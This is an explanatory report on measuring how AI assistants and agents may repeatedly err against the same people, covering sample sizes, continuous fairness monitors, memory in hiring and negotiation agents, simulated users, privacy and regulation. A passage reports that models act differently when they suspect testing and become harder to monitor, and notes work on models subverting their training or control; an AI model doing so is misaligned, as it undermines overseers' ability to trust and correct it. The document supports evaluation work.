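Suppose an evaluator wants to tell an error rate of 10% in one group from 11% in another. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and requires an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If all encounters are independent, the number needed in each group is

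n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89] / 0.01²

or about 14,700 encounters.

Encounters with the same person are not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands someone once tends to do so again. If each person contributes m encounters and the correlation between any two of a person's errors is ρ, the evaluator must multiply n, the number of encounters needed if they were independent, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 encounters per person and a correlation of just 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, so each group needs about 880 people and 88,000 encounters.

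| Encounters per person | Encounters per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,700 | 14,700 |
| 10 | 21,400 | 2,140 |
| 100 | 88,000 | 880 |
| 500 | 382,000 | 765 |

Following each person for longer soon stops helping, because even with unlimited encounters the evaluator would need about 740 people per group. An evaluator who ignored the correlation among each person's encounters and collected 14,700 encounters from 147 people would have far too few people, and would often mistake a few unlucky users for a difference between groups.

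The evaluator also wants to measure the correlation, because it affects how unevenly errors fall across people. At a 10% error rate, people with 100 encounters each get 10 errors on average. The standard deviation is 3 if errors are independent, but it rises to 7.3 if the correlation is 0.05, and some people then get far more than 10 errors. Comparing the worst-off users takes a larger panel. To distinguish a group in which 4% of people pass some threshold of total errors from one in which 6% do, an evaluator needs about 1,860 people per group, however many encounters each person has.

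Simulated pairs require fewer users than unrelated groups, because the two members of a pair differ in only one attribute. With 50 sessions per user, two unrelated groups would need about 1,000 users each. If the error rates of pair members have a correlation of 0.5, about 500 pairs are enough.

### Alarms that can run continuously

An assistant may change every few weeks, so one test is not enough. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If a company tests fresh data every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within two years, even if nothing is wrong.

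*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A *pointwise* monitor has a small chance of error at each moment, so it will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever, whereas a *uniform* monitor has only a small chance of ever being wrong. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors of both kinds that estimate demographic parity and equal opportunity, updating after every decision. These monitors rely on the assumption that the system's behaviour follows a Markov chain, so they could go wrong if decisions depend on a long history that the chain leaves out.

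One way to build a uniform monitor is to bet against fairness. Start with an imaginary dollar. In each round, take one user from group A and one from group B, and update the money by

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ × (error for B − error for A))

where an error counts as 1, a correct answer as 0, and the stake λ is fixed before the result is known. With λ = 0.2, the money grows by 20% if only B's user gets an error and shrinks by 20% if only A's user does. If the two groups have equal error rates, the bet is fair, and on average the money neither grows nor shrinks. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 to one in 20. The evaluator can look after every round and raise the alarm at $20, and the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% for as long as the test runs.

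If the true error rates are 10% and 20%, the money reaches $20 after roughly 200 pairs. If they are 10% and 11%, it takes about 11,000 pairs even with the best stake, so detecting a small difference still takes a lot of data with continuous checking. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents tests of this type for deployed models and includes results on three standard fairness datasets. The methods can handle changes in the model or the population, and data collected for another purpose.

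The guarantee can fail when the same people return. Once an evaluator has seen that a user in group B gets many errors, a bet on that user's next encounter is no longer fair, even if the groups are equal on average. A simple solution is to make one bet per pair of people, using each person's share of errors over the whole quarter. This also makes the alarm a person-level measure.

A *cumulative sum chart* answers a different question, whether something has recently got worse. Suppose a panel has 100 encounters a week and normally sees 10 errors. The evaluator keeps a score:

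new score = old score + errors − 12, or 0 if that is negative

In a normal week the score falls towards zero. If the weekly errors are 9, 14, 15, 16, 15 and 15, the scores are 0, 2, 5, 9, 12 and 15. An alarm set at 15 would sound in the sixth week, though no single week looked alarming. A running average would react more slowly. After 1,000 encounters with a 10% error rate, another 100 at 20% would raise the average only to 10.9%.

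Unlike the betting test, a cumulative sum chart will eventually give a false alarm, and the designer chooses how rarely. If errors are independent and stay at 10%, the chart above would give a false alarm about once every few decades. A company could also keep a chart for each user, to find the people for whom errors accumulate. But if each chart has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm per year, a million users would produce about a thousand false alarms a year. A sensible response to an alarm would therefore be to have a person check that user's history, not to make an automatic correction.

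### Agents that screen and negotiate

When an agent judges people other than its user, the evaluator has to follow those people. For a recruiting agent, the evaluator could submit the same matched applicants to 50 vacancies in turn, with a simulated recruiter chatting to the agent between vacancies. One run would preserve the agent's memory and another would wipe it before each vacancy. If more applicants are rejected from all 50 with memory than without, the memory is adding systemic rejection. The evaluator also needs to compare both rates with the independence baseline, because an agent without memory can still misread a CV the same way each time.

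In negotiation, a poor result in one round may become the starting point for the next. Suppose two equally good employees start on the same salary and use agents to negotiate a raise every year, and one agent gets 4% each time and the other 3%. The raises differ by only one point in any single negotiation, but after ten years the second employee earns about 9% less. The gap would be larger if the employer's agent kept a record of who had accepted low raises and offered them less the next time.

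A tester can separate the two effects by running the same simulated pairs with and without wiping the memory of the employer's agent each year. If the gap between pair members grows when the memory is wiped, that growth comes from repeated small losses, since each year's salary carries over to the next. Any further growth when the agent keeps its memory comes from what it has learned about the employee. The tester should score the final salary as well as each deal, and record whether the weaker negotiator ever found out that better terms were available.

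### Simulated users, and models that notice tests

Simulated users may not behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared language models playing customers with real customers. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. The simulated customers were also uniformly polite, gave more precise details and complained less. This creates an "easy mode" for the agent under test, so an assistant could pass even if it fails people who write tersely and lose their temper. In *Momento*, the model that played the user was also one of the agents tested, which may have made the user unusually easy for that agent to understand.

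According to *Long-term Measurements*, most simulators cover only a few sessions, and the models produce increasingly unrealistic scenarios as the simulated period gets longer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies directly compare simulated users with real ones.

Comparing paired users removes some of this error. If a simulator makes both users too polite to the same degree, much of the effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. It doesn't cancel if the simulator plays one of them as a stereotype, or if the assistant treats people unequally only when they are rude. A panel allows a better check, because an evaluator could simulate its members from their first ten sessions, predict the next forty, and compare the prediction with what happened.

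Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This work concerns dangerous behaviour by models, not unequal treatment of users, so it is unclear how much these problems would affect a test with 50 mundane sessions. A comparison with real use would also help here. If a gap between groups is small in the simulation and large in the panel, the simulation missed something, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested.

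### Linking histories without exposing them

An AI assistant's logs may contain details of someone's illnesses, debts and quarrels, and linking those logs reveals more about the person than the separate logs do. Evaluators have three main options.

| Approach | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | Encounters with several companies, plus outcomes such as income or health | Small, and volunteers may differ from other users |
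| Pseudonymous identifiers | Every user's history within one company | A long history can identify someone without a name |
| Aggregate-only analysis | Totals chosen in advance | Cannot answer a question nobody planned for |

No company holds a person's whole history, and only the panel readily solves this problem. Someone may use one firm's assistant at work and another's at home, while a third firm's agent screens their job applications. If each system makes three mistakes about them in a year, no firm sees more than three of the nine. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their data, so panel members could collect their records from each company and pass them on. They could not easily recover decisions by agents they never knew about.

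Companies could instead share a pseudonymous identifier, but then a single leak would expose a person's dealings with all of them. For most purposes that risk seems unjustified, at least until someone has tried the panel on a large scale.

To detect repetition with aggregate-only analysis, a company should first count each person's errors, then release only how many people had 0 to 4, 5 to 9, or 10 or more errors. It can do this without keeping the conversations. A cumulative sum chart, for example, requires storing only one number per person.

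OpenAI has previewed a related arrangement called Private Safety Processing, in which software analyses customers' content without giving staff access, discards it, and keeps only narrowly defined signals that a customer has seriously abused the system. A similar process could keep a count of a system's mistakes about each customer, though someone outside the company would have to verify the count.

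Adding random noise protects privacy further but makes estimates less precise. Suppose 10,000 users' devices report whether they had ten or more errors, but each device sends the true answer only half the time and otherwise answers yes or no at random. Nobody can tell whether a given "yes" is true. If the real share is 3%, the estimate will typically have a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, about five times as wide as without the noise. With a margin that wide, the estimate would not reveal small groups, in which the harm may be concentrated.

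### Who could require or conduct it

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to evaluate AI systems across repeated encounters. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 requires that high-risk systems which keep learning after release limit the risk of biased outputs influencing their later inputs. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, their interaction with other AI systems. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but daily use alone does not make an ordinary assistant high-risk.

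These provisions would support person-level monitoring but do not clearly require it. The first addresses feedback, and there is no feedback when a fixed model rejects the same applicant fifty times. The second lets providers decide what counts as performance, so they could comply by tracking only error rates. The Act also lets organisations that use high-risk systems delete their logs after six months in many cases, whereas pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for eleven months.

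Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly gained time. The delay has one advantage for measuring cumulative harm, because the remaining standards could still specify measures that follow individuals.

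New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as under the four-fifths rule. The audit may draw on several employers' data, but it pools them into group rates, so a vendor could pass every year while its tool rejected the same people at every employer. The city could close this gap by requiring vendors that already hold a common applicant ID, as pymetrics did, to report the share of repeat applicants who received no recommendation, alongside the independence baseline.

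Outside assessors working inside AI companies could in principle examine histories that the companies do not release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. METR's first report from this work, on the pace of Anthropic's research, appeared in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

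OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

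These assessments cover the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not what happens to users over months. Apollo Research describes six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert their own training or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to some models, internal alignment tests and transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Six weeks is also too short to follow anyone, unless the assessors can use existing records.

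The terms could change, since the practice is new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. An agreement could let evaluators run person-level counts on pseudonymous logs inside the company and publish only the totals. Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined, so if it asked for users' linked histories, the public would learn whether OpenAI declined.
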